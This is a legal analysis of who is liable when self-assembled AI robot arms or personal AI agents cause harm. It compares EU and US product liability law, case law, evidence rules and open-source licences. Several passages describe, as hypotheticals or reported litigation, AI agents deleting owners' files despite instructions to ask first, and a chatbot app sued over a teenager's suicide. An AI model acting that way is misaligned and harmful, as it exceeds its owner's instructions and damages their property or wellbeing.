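The doctrine can protect a supplier that had some reason to suspect a danger. In *Romans v. Texas Instruments, Inc* (2013), the Ohio Court of Appeals dealt with a 2008 house fire that killed Peter Romans's wife and two of their children. Romans alleged that the fire had started in the family's parked Ford Expedition, in a switch that turns off the cruise control when the driver brakes. The parties disputed whether the fire had started there or was arson, but that question was not before the court.

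Sensata, formerly a division of Texas Instruments, had made the switch. A thin plastic film inside it kept brake fluid away from the electrical contacts. Ford and Sensata had discussed the specification at length, but Ford made the final decisions. Ford also chose how to mount the switch and connected it to a circuit that stayed live when the engine was off.

Federal investigators later found that a switch could start a fire in a parked car only if three conditions were present: constant power, a brake system with enough vacuum to flip the film back and forth, and a switch that did not point straight down. The court held that the switch itself was not defective, because it met Ford's specification, which included a test of 500,000 pressure cycles, and became dangerous only through Ford's choices. The court also held that Sensata had not substantially participated in designing the vehicle.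 Sensata had helped design the switch, but some discussion with the customer is a normal part of making any component.

After fires in other Ford models, Sensata advised Ford in 1999 to take the switch off constant power, but Ford left the circuit unchanged in the Expedition. The court still found that Sensata had no duty to warn Expedition owners, because Sensata's knowledge concerned the other models and Ford had reassured it about the rest. The case against Sensata ended, but the claims against Ford continued.

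This reasoning could clear every supplier of parts for a self-assembled arm, because the arm injures someone only when delayed camera images are combined with a model that needs prompt ones, and a hobbyist chose that combination. However, the court could call the switch sound partly because Ford, an expert buyer, had specified what it had to withstand. A hobbyist writes no specification, so a court would have to judge each part by the uses its supplier should have foreseen. Veen describes a 2007 California appeal ruling that did this for an airbag part supplied to Ford. The supplier, Autoliv, had to show that the benefits of the part's design outweighed its foreseeable risks, and it had offered no evidence of that.

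### Parts that someone adds later

A kit maker may also face a claim over a part it never supplied, such as a model the buyer downloaded. American courts have worked out most of the law on this in lawsuits over asbestos in warships.

Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of the aircraft carrier *Oriskany* in the 1960s and died decades later of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued Crane and Warren, which had supplied valves and pumps for the ship at least twenty years before he worked on it. Some of this equipment originally had asbestos seals inside, but the Navy had long since replaced them with other companies' products, and other companies had made the insulation on the outside. In 2009 a California appeal court let the claims go ahead. It held that a manufacturer is liable for dangerous products with which its own product "will necessarily be used",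 and that the component parts defence covers only multi-use parts.

The California Supreme Court's *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012) reversed that decision. A manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. A foreseeable combination is not enough. The judges thought that a wider rule would make companies study everything people might use with their products, and that the many resulting warnings would leave users worse informed. They also pointed out that manufacturers with no business relationship cannot press each other to improve safety or share its cost. By contrast, the European Directive expressly makes the foreseeable effect of other products relevant to whether a product is defective.

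The exceptions in *O'Neil* are important for robot arms. The court accepted an earlier ruling against makers of power tools whose only use was to grind metal with other companies' abrasive discs. The tools gave off no dust themselves, but using them as intended always produced it. The court also accepted a ruling about a factory bin that its maker had designed for one site, where a worker cleaning the bin caught her arm in a rotating shaft overhead. The bin maker had sent someone to the site who never noticed the shaft. The court also quoted New York's highest court on cases very close to interaction failures, in which two sound products together create a danger and each maker has a duty to warn about it.

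In a footnote, the court said the case might be stronger against a maker whose product needs a defective part to work, but it did not decide the point. Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Two Navy veterans had developed cancer after working near pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos to function as intended. The manufacturers had delivered much of this equipment as bare metal, and the Navy had added the asbestos. The families could not recover much from the asbestos makers, which had gone bankrupt.

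By six votes to three, the justices rejected both of the simple rules on offer. Liability for every foreseeable combination would burden manufacturers and bury users in warnings. A complete defence for makers of bare metal would ignore the fact that the equipment maker often knows more than the asbestos maker about the danger of the finished system. Instead, a manufacturer must warn when:

- its product requires the addition of a part;
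- it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses;
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise this.

The rule applies, among other situations, when a product would be useless without the added part or when its maker directs the user to add it.

The court limited its ruling to negligence claims under maritime law. The ruling is in tension with section 5. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* explains that comment b generally limits a supplier's duty to warn to the risks of its own product. But the justices drew on decisions of the highest courts of New York and Maryland, so a similar rule already applies on land in some states.

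The *DeVries* rule fits a personal agent fairly well. An agent program does nothing until the user connects a language model, and its publisher knows more than the model's vendor about what the model will be able to delete. If the publisher learns that the combination tends to lose instructions and erase files, it should warn users under this rule. The rule fits a robot kit less well. The kit also needs a control program, but most control programs do not make an arm dangerous in the way that asbestos made a pump dangerous, and people generally understand that a moving arm can hit them. For the rule to apply, the kit maker would have to know about a particular hidden danger, such as a common delay in the camera images.

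### Why the builder faces only negligence

Strict liability under the Restatement applies to those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing" products (section 1, reproduced in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*). Some states set a similar limit by statute. Texas courts must use the definition in the state's Products Liability Act, which covers a person in the business of putting a product or part into the stream of commerce for a commercial purpose. A hobbyist who builds one arm and uses it at home sells nothing and is not in business. Even if the hobbyist sold the arm second-hand a year later, strict liability would normally not apply, because it does not cover occasional private sales.

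The guest therefore has to show that the hobbyist was careless, as in Europe. The two systems differ on the café owner with the self-built arm, who is liable without fault under the Directive. An American court would probably require proof of negligence, because the owner uses the arm but does not distribute it. *O'Neil* cites a 1995 ruling in which California refused to hold a hotel strictly liable for a guest's fall in a bathtub the hotel had neither built nor marketed. The comparison is imperfect because the café owner did build the arm.

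Section 5 also poses a technical problem because the builder is not a seller. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property "distributed commercially", and nobody distributed the finished arm. A kit maker whose parts are sound could argue that there is no "product" into which it helped to integrate anything, so the second ground of liability cannot apply. Komatsu and Sensata did not have this argument. It does not affect claims over a defective part, because the part itself was sold. Amateur-built aircraft raise much the same question. A court might well reject the argument, since it would excuse a supplier that had designed the whole system merely because the buyer assembled it.

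### Whether a model is a product

A model vendor can also argue that strict liability does not apply because a model is not a product. The Restatement's definition covers tangible property and other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way. American courts have usually refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, and they disagree about apps. In 2022, a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product, in a suit by a person struck by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. In 2023, a California judge found that Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state let product claims proceed over particular functions of social media platforms.

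The best-known ruling on AI is the May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims arising from its ideas or expressions. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

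The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's note on the ruling, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, is an overstatement. The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, assuming Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts need not follow her. The headline on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, is more accurate.

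Her distinction helps people injured by robots. A chatbot's words are at least arguably expression, whereas a model's command to turn a shoulder motor forty degrees expresses nothing. The guest's complaint is entirely about how the model functions, as is that of an owner whose agent erased a folder. Both would still have to overcome the objection that software is not tangible. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, doubts that courts will follow scholars who want them to stop asking what a product is and instead look for the party best placed to prevent harm. She points out that judges keep separating the product-like aspects of software from the rest, often painstakingly. Her prediction seems right, and a downloaded file that does a machine's job is on the product-like side of that division.

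### Google as the maker of a part

The second ruling in *Garcia* concerns suppliers. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component. Google replied that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025).

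Judge Conway applied section 5 and let the claim proceed. Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the system, which supported the claim that it had supplied a part. She also alleged that Google provided cloud computing without which Character.AI could not have existed. The judge held that this supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models. The alleged defect was the integrated model's human-like manner.

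This is a generous reading of substantial participation. The judge cited a case in which a company that designed car seats with the carmaker had not done enough to meet the test, and the Ohio court thought Sensata's long discussions with Ford were ordinary business. Renting out computers, even very specialised ones, seems to involve a company less in designing a chatbot than those discussions involved Sensata in designing a car.

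The judge also held that, to the extent Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public, she had not alleged that Google supplied a part. This may be the more important passage for model vendors. A vendor of an open-weight model might try to use it, since it too has made its technology public. But the judge compared Google's position with that of drug companies whose package labels a competitor had copied. A company that reads a published method and builds its own model is like that competitor. A hobbyist who downloads the trained model runs the vendor's own product, and the passage does not seem to cover that.

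Sayidali concludes that suppliers which customise and integrate their models for others should check that the resulting system is safe, or make safety tests a condition of using the model. This is sensible advice for a supplier with a business partner. But a supplier that publishes a file and never hears from the people who use it does not count as participating under section 5, so the ruling on Google gives the guest little help. The ruling might even encourage suppliers to avoid involvement with the people who use their models.

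In January 2026 the parties reported that they had agreed to settle, so no court will test the allegations. Whether AI software is a product has since come up in other cases. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. No appeals court seems to have ruled yet on whether an AI model is a product, and almost all of this litigation concerns finished chatbots, whose maker is easy to identify.

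### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the point by statute. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Individuals, classes of plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue. The bill would bar developers from using contracts to waive rights or limit their liability unreasonably.

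Deployers, the people or organisations that put an AI system to use, would be liable if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If a home user counts as a deployer, this would divide responsibility for a robot arm fairly clearly in some cases. A hobbyist who runs the model as downloaded has not modified it, so its developer would be liable for its defects. A hobbyist who retrains the model on a few dozen recordings of cups may have substantially modified it, and could then owe the guest damages they cannot pay. The division is less helpful for an interaction failure, because connecting a model to a slow control program modifies neither of them. It also would not help with a faulty motor, which is not an AI system, but ordinary state law already covers that.

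The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it. California has passed a narrower law, AB 316. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to include the hobbyist as well as the vendor. The law does not make anyone liable, and defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

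### The robot arm in an American court

Suppose that the accident happens in the United States and the guest's loss is $100,000.

If the motor limiter was faulty, the guest has a good claim. The part was defective in itself because it departed from its own design, so the kit maker is strictly liable under the first ground of section 5. The guest may still recover less than in Europe. If a jury puts 40 per cent of the fault on the hobbyist, the kit maker owes only $60,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

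If the model mistook the guest's face for the place where the cup belonged, the guest must first persuade the court that the model is a product, and then that its design was defective. In Ohio, Romans lost on the second point partly because he could not show that a safer switch had been feasible when Sensata made his. He pointed to a competitor's switch but had no evidence of its design at the time. The guest would likewise need an expert to show that the vendor could have trained a safer model, or added a check that stops the arm near a face, at reasonable cost. The Directive does not require proof of a safer alternative. Such evidence may be easier to get for models than for switches, because an expert can run several published models on the same scene and compare them.

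If the numbers of two motors were swapped, the guest's claim would concern the kit's instructions. The instructions are part of the kit, so the component parts doctrine does not protect the kit maker if they were inadequate. If the instructions were clear, the guest has only a negligence claim against the hobbyist.

The delayed camera images are the hardest case. Each part meets its specification, so the first ground of section 5 fails unless the guest can show that a reasonable designer would have allowed for the delay. The second ground requires a supplier that helped to design the combination. A kit maker that published a guide naming the control program and the model arguably played a large part in deciding which parts suit the arm, one of the examples in comment e. The kit maker would answer that a guide is only technical advice, which is not enough alone. That argument looks stronger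 if the guide lists several options, and weaker if the kit works with only one combination and the kit maker chose it. Otherwise the guest must argue that makers of two sound products have to warn of the danger the products create together, a theory few courts have had occasion to apply.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* offers a court some help here. It divides the life of an AI system into programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and would have courts consider expertise, the best moment for precautions, foreseeability, the context in which the system operates, and how far each party took part in the harmful outcome. In the case of the delayed images, expertise points to the model vendor and the program's author. The best moment for a precaution was probably when the author wrote the program, which could have measured the delay and stopped the arm when it grew too long. The home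 setting, with guests at the table, was foreseeable to anyone who advertised the arm for clearing cups. Participation points to the hobbyist, who brought the parts together but had the least expertise of anyone. On balance the program's author looks like the best candidate for liability, but would be liable under section 5 only if the program counted as defective for lacking such a check.

The owner of the agent that deletes files also faces a problem with the type of loss, because Section 5 covers harm to persons or property and American courts disagree on whether lost data is property. An owner who paid $2,000 to recover family photos might have no product liability claim for that cost, even if the defect is clear and the publisher is easy to identify.

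## Proving which part caused the harm

In both Europe and the United States, the guest's claim depends on which part failed, but after the accident nobody may be able to tell. Suppose the blow wrecked the motor with the limiter, the control program saved no camera images, and the model, whose movements are partly random, does something different each time the hobbyist lays the table again. The guest then has to build a case from the remaining evidence.

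### What the suppliers must hand over

Article 10(1) of the European Union's Directive requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. National law sets the standard of proof, which according to recital 48 is often a high degree of probability. Article 9 and the rest of Article 10 lighten this burden.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order can require the defendant to compile new documents from information it already holds (recital 42), and the court can require the evidence to be presented in a form that is easy to understand. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. The guest could ask the kit maker for its inspection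 records on that batch of motors, the program's author for reports of late images, and the model vendor for its tests on scenes with people in them.

However, Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case, and the best evidence is probably on the hobbyist's computer: the software versions, the settings, the order in which the hobbyist numbered the motors, and any logs. If the guest sues only the suppliers, the hobbyist is a third party, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The hobbyist may hand over the computer out of friendship, but has a reason not to if they suspect they made a wiring mistake. Anyone could also destroy the record innocently by reinstalling the program. Suing the hobbyist as well may not help, because that claim would be for carelessness and Article 9 concerns claims over defective products. If the arm hits the hobbyist instead, the hobbyist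 is the claimant, and a supplier that shows it needs the logs for its defence can get them under Article 9(2).

Suppliers may not have much to disclose either. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer offering a model through its own servers can log how people use it. But the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a downloaded model may be unable to show which model the attacker used. The need to prove causation therefore rewards developers for making their models downloadable, which is the riskier form of release.

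A downloaded model has one advantage as evidence. Its file stays the same, so an expert can run the same model that moved the arm. The vendor of a rented model can change or retire it the week after an agent deletes someone's family files, and the model may no longer behave the same way when the owner tests it. The vendor may have kept the old version, but the Directive doesn't expressly require this.

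### When a court must presume a defect

Article 10(2) lists three situations in which the court must presume that a product was defective, although the defendant can always rebut the presumption.

If the program's author ignores an order to produce timing tests, the court must presume that the program was defective. Under Article 10(3), once the court has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. It is unclear whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. If it does, the author could owe the full €100,000 even though the program was the least likely cause.

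Another is a breach of a mandatory safety rule that protects against the kind of damage that occurred. According to recital 46, this includes selling a product without the legally required means to log its operation. The logging duty in the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, and an arm that passes cups at home is unlikely to be one, so the missing logs may not help the guest.

The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes. An arm that swings into a guest's face looks like an equally obvious malfunction, and the presumption would probably apply against an integrator. But nobody placed the finished arm on the market, so the guest must show that the motor, the model or the program obviously malfunctioned, and the parties dispute which of them did.

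Under recital 30, a court can treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital's example is life-sustaining medical devices, but copies of an AI model are more alike than any two pacemakers. A successful claim over one version of a model could therefore help everyone that version later injures.

### Three suspects and the word "likely"

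Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving them after disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. Some of the guest's difficulty comes from missing records rather than complexity, but the words "in particular" mean that Article 10(4) can also cover other sources of difficulty.

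The Directive does not define "likely". Suppose that, after disclosure, experts put the chance that a defect in the limiter caused the injury at 40 per cent, in the model at 35 per cent and in the control program at 25 per cent, though real experts would rarely be so exact. On these figures, a defect in one of the three parts certainly caused the injury, but the claimant could not meet a more-likely-than-not test against any one supplier.

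| Meaning of "likely" | Who is liable to the guest | Who bears the €100,000 if the liable suppliers divide it by the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50 per cent | Nobody | The guest |
| More likely than any other cause | Kit maker | Kit maker |
| At least one chance in three | Kit maker and model vendor | Kit maker about €53,000, model vendor about €47,000 |
| At least one chance in five | All three suppliers | Kit maker €40,000, model vendor €35,000, program author €25,000 |

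The word ordinarily means more than 50 per cent, and a cautious judge would probably read it that way. That reading would help claimants in countries whose courts normally require near certainty, but it would add nothing in countries whose courts already require only more than 50 per cent, which is an odd result for a law that is supposed to harmonise protection.

The text gives some support for a lower threshold. Recital 48 requires the claimant to show only that the defect is "a likely cause" of the damage, and an accident can have more than one likely cause. Article 11(1)(c) requires a manufacturer to prove that something is "probable", which suggests that "likely" is a lower standard, though the other language versions may not make this distinction. However, recital 48 is also meant to avoid reversing the burden of proof. If one chance in five were enough, almost every supplier in a case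 like this would have to prove that it was not responsible.

It is also unsettled whether a court may presume a defect in each of several makers' parts. The guest could argue that Article 10(4) applies to each claim separately, that each supplier can rebut the presumption, and that Article 12 already makes suppliers jointly and severally liable for the same damage. The suppliers would answer that only one of the three parts was defective, so the court would knowingly make two false findings. This objection is strong. The guest's best reply is that otherwise all three would escape liability, although one of them is certainly responsible.

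That reply fails if the hobbyist may have caused the accident. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the hobbyist caused it by swapping two motors, with nobody else at fault, the suppliers' figures fall to 28, 24.5 and 17.5 per cent. In three out of ten such accidents, no supplier's part would have been defective.

No court has ruled on these questions, because the Directive is so new. How courts interpret "likely" will affect what suppliers choose to record. If it means more than 50 per cent, suppliers are safest when nobody can tell what happened, but with a lower threshold they need records to clear themselves.

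### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

An American claimant normally has to identify a specific defect and show that it more likely than not caused the harm. As an exception, Section 3 of the Restatement allows a jury to infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect and this one was not solely the result of something else.

In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (31 August 2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, limited the exception. Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands in 2016 when, by her account, the airbags went off for no reason and she hit a hillside. The airbag control module should have recorded the event but did not. Coates argued that this was the "functional equivalent of destruction" of the evidence. The judges disagreed because she still had the car and the module, and nobody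 had taken the module apart, though her own expert had proposed doing so. They added that her evidence would have been too weak anyway, after 14 years, three owners, more than 93,000 miles and several repairs.

The judges acknowledged that courts disagree on whether a plaintiff can rely on the inference when the product survives. A court that follows *Coates* would expect the guest to test the surviving motors, program and model file before relying on the inference, even if the program had kept no log.

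The inference suits the wrecked limiter better, but the guest would still have to deal with other explanations. Under Section 3's commentary, courts should consider whether someone altered the product after the sale, and a hobbyist has handled every part of a self-assembled arm. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, repeated in 2008 that a plaintiff who cannot point to a specific flaw must "exclude all other causes" not attributable to the defendants. The Third Circuit judges used a looser test, that the defect be the "most likely cause". The limiter meets that wording at 40 per cent, but the judges also required a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, so the kit maker should win.

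Reports of similar accidents may be the guest's best evidence, since courts accept them as circumstantial proof of a defect and open-source projects usually publish their bug reports. Ten reports of the same kit's motors exceeding their force limit could raise the probability that the limiter caused the harm from 40 per cent to well over half.

Ramakrishnan would extend the inference to negligence claims against AI developers. If a model misbehaves in a clearly flawed way, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This would help a guest who can show that the model aimed the arm at a face, but not one who cannot show whether the model or the limiter failed.

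### The two hunters and the 200 drug makers

American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof when a plaintiff could not identify which defendant caused the harm. *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in the Supreme Court of California, arose from a quail hunt. Two hunters fired at a bird in the direction of a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which of the two guns it came from. Both shooters had been careless, and both would have escaped liability if Summers had to prove whose shot hit him, so the court held both liable for the whole loss unless one could prove that the shot was not his.

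This rule, called alternative liability, would fit the guest's case only if all three parts were defective. Suppose the limiter was faulty, the model often mistook faces for cups, and the program lacked a reasonable check for late images, but only one of these flaws caused the blow. The three suppliers would then be in the hunters' position. In the 40-35-25 example, though, only one supplier sold a defective part, and the other two did nothing wrong.

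*Summers* relied on *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), which looks closer to the guest's case. A patient was injured while unconscious during an operation and could not identify who had done wrong. The court still made the doctors and a nurse explain what had happened. But those defendants controlled the instruments that caused the harm. The suppliers of the arm's parts were not present, and only the hobbyist controlled the arm.

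The Supreme Court of California took another approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage, had given her a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The court refused to apply *Summers* unchanged because the responsible company might not be among the few she had sued. Instead, it allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay a part of the judgment equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

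Market-share liability does not fit the robot arm, because the guest knows who made each part but not which one caused the harm. Sindell knew what had harmed her and could not identify its maker. The rule could be useful if the hobbyist had bought an unlabelled motor that several factories make to the same unsafe design. If those factories had 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, they would owe $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000 of a $100,000 loss.

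The reasoning in *Sindell* could apply more widely than its rule. The majority accepted that a company might pay for an injury it had not caused, because over many cases each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. A court could likewise divide the guest's loss 40-35-25, according to the odds that each supplier's part caused it, and across a hundred such accidents each supplier would pay for about the harm its parts had caused. That works only if the odds come from real failure rates and not from an expert's guess about one accident. Three of the seven judges dissented in *Sindell* because a defendant could be liable even though it had probably played no part in the injury, and the same objection applies here.

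Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax the proof of causation when the usual rules would shut out a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. The most important example is asbestos litigation. Courts may not yet see a few people hurt by home-built robot arms as such a category.

### What to record where the parts connect

Better records would make many of these rules unnecessary. Researchers who build teams of language-model agents that pass work to each other also need to know which agent made a task fail, which they call failure attribution. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that use the complete record of a run to identify the responsible agent, the critical step and the reason for the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, records the input, the output and the component that acted at each step.

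Failure-attribution methods usually look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, as *DCFA* (2026) explains. This resembles the legal question of whether the harm would have happened without the defect, but courts can hold several parties liable, while most of these methods name one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a failed run can contain several decisive mistakes and, by convention, blames the earliest. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* blames a later checker if it was supposed to catch the mistake and did not.

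Suppose the model aims at the guest's face and a faulty limiter fails to restrict the force. Fixing either fault would have prevented the eye injury. The earliest-mistake convention assigns fault to the model, while the benchmark's rule assigns it to the limiter if the limiter's job was to catch such errors. The method in *ASCon* (2026) is closer to what a court needs because it can identify several faulty agents and lists each one's faulty steps and types of failure.

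Automated attribution is not yet reliable enough to decide a lawsuit. *DCFA* reports that existing methods are often shallow and get worse on long records. An expert witness could still use the record itself. For the robot arm, it would need to contain:

- each camera image, with the time the camera took it;
- the exact version of the model and its settings, including the number that fixes its random choices;
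- every command from the model to the program and from the program to the motors;
- the position and current that each motor reports back.

All of these records have to be timestamped by one clock, since separate clocks could easily differ by the third of a second at issue. An expert could then recognise a faulty limiter by a current above its limit, and could run the saved images through the model again to see whether it still aims at the face. Swapped motors are harder to spot because each motor responds under the wrong number, so commands and replies match, and only the images show that the shoulder turned instead of the wrist.

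For a personal agent, the most useful record is the exact text the program sent to the model before each action. If the agent deleted something without asking, despite the owner's instruction to ask first, this text shows whether the program left out the instruction or the model received it and failed to follow it.

The control program is the natural place to keep the record, because everything passes through it. But its author may be at fault, and the hobbyist could delete or edit a file stored on their own computer. The program could send a short digital fingerprint of each entry to an outside server, which would reveal later changes without uploading pictures of the guests. It could also keep only the last few minutes of the record, as a car's crash recorder keeps only the moments around a collision.

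If late camera images caused the accident, the record would prove the delay but not whose part was defective.

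## Open-source models: licences, disclaimers and modified copies

If the guest proves that the model caused the accident, the model's publisher may point to its licence, which gives other people permission to copy, run and change the file. Free licences almost always include a clause disclaiming the publisher's liability. LeRobot's licence includes one, as do the licences of most models that a hobbyist would run on the arm.

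### What the licences exclude

The MIT licence, one of the most common open-source licences, lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as every copy includes the copyright notice and licence text (Open Source Initiative, *The MIT License*). The software comes "as is", which means that the authors promise nothing about its quality or fitness for any purpose. They also accept no liability for claims arising from it, whether in contract or in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability.

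The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) is longer and more cautious. Section 7 makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether using the software is appropriate. Section 8 excludes the contributors' liability to the user as far as the law allows, and mentions deliberate and grossly negligent acts as possible exceptions. Under Section 9, people who pass the software on may offer a warranty and charge for it, but they must then cover any claims that the original contributors face because of that warranty.

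Publishers of large open-weight models have adapted these texts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI based its licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on the MIT licence. Moonshot AI disclaims responsibility for the software and for "any output and results therefrom", which would include an agent's command to delete a folder. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* goes further by requiring users to cover Meta's losses (indemnify it) from third-party claims over their use of the model.

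### Whom the licences bind

A licence binds the people who accept it. The hobbyist arguably accepts it by downloading the model and using the permissions it grants. The guest has accepted nothing, and two people cannot agree between themselves to take away a third person's rights. The guest's position is therefore the same under the MIT wording, which covers any claim, as under the Apache wording, which covers only claims by the user.

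After openpilot appeared under the MIT licence in 2016, several lawyers discussed liability for the software in IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* Michael Overly, who works on software licences, thought the licence protected developers against people who download the code but not against injured outsiders, who could sue for negligence. For full protection, a developer would also need users to promise to use the software only for research, harm nobody, and pay any damages the developer owed.

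Meta's indemnity clause is a promise of this last kind. If the guest won €100,000 from Meta, Meta could demand the money from the hobbyist. Article 15 of the European Directive would not prevent this, because it protects only the injured person. EU rules on unfair consumer terms might. Even if they don't, few hobbyists have €100,000, so Meta would probably bear most of the loss.

The licence matters more when the hobbyist is the victim. In Europe, Article 15 stops a publisher from limiting by contract what an injured person can claim under the Directive, and this applies to deleted family photos as well as to an injured eye. In the United States, section 18 of the Restatement (Third) says that disclaimers and waivers do not defeat a product liability claim when a new product harms a person, but the section does not cover harm to property. A court could therefore enforce the "as is" clause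 against the owner who spent $2,000 recovering files that an agent had deleted, leaving that owner with no claim.

US sales law gives a similar result. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, lets a seller exclude implied warranties with words such as "as is". However, it presumes that a term limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. In many states, a warranty to the buyer also protects guests in the buyer's home, so the guest could rely on it against the seller of the arm kit. But a valid "as is" sale would leave both of them without a warranty, so the guest is better off with a claim in tort. It is also doubtful whether the Code applies to a free download, since nobody has sold anything.

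American software companies have relied on disclaimers for decades. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how courts threw out such terms for physical goods in the twentieth century but left them in place for software, and predicts that AI may end this exception. The essay argues for contracts, possibly negotiated by AI systems, that divide the risk in advance and protect developers from tort claims in return. A reader objected that the harder question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. The essay suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but this suggestion is aimed at commercial users. A hobbyist who downloads a free model has little reason to buy cover for guests who might be injured.

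### Published code as speech

Some lawyers think publishers of free code do not need a disclaimer, because published code is not a product. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told IEEE Spectrum that code is like instructions, and that the First Amendment generally protects people who publish instructions, even dangerous ones. Lawrence Rosen, a specialist in open-source law, agreed that the code was "not a product", but Larry Coben, who litigates product liability cases, said he did not know.

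American court decisions support both sides. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court accepted that navigation charts for pilots are products, comparing them to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be a product too. Later decisions on computer code also support both sides. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001, another upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does when somebody runs it.

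The speech argument is therefore plausible for the source code of a control program, which people can read and learn from. It is weak for a model, because people don't read its several billion numbers to find out what its publisher thinks. Walsh finds the distinction between expressive and functional code unconvincing, particularly where users have to combine the software with hardware themselves. That argument was stronger when combining them took skill, but hobbyists can now do it by copying a few commands from a guide.

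Europe had a shorter version of the same debate. In its 2022 proposal, quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the European Commission wrote that source code was not a product because it was "pure information". The final text excludes only "mere" source code. That word matters for programs like LeRobot, which is written in Python, a language that computers run directly from the source files. If the exclusion covered every source file, an author could avoid liability by choosing such a language. It makes more sense to exclude code only as a text to read, and to treat it as a product once people run it.

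### Free software under the Directive

Article 2(2) of the Directive separately excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside the course of a commercial activity. The legislators feared that liability would discourage volunteers from publishing, and they cited innovation and research as the reasons in recital 14.

Article 2(2)'s exemption for non-commercial free and open-source software changes less than it seems to, because the Directive covers only products supplied commercially. Recital 14 describes such software as by definition not on the market. A model therefore does not need an approved open-source licence to escape liability. If a university group publishes a robot model with a licence that forbids military use, the model may not count as free and open-source software, but the group has probably not supplied it commercially.

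The harder task is to decide what counts as commercial. The recitals in the European Union's text give several indications:

- Charging a price for the software makes the supply commercial.
- So does asking for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.
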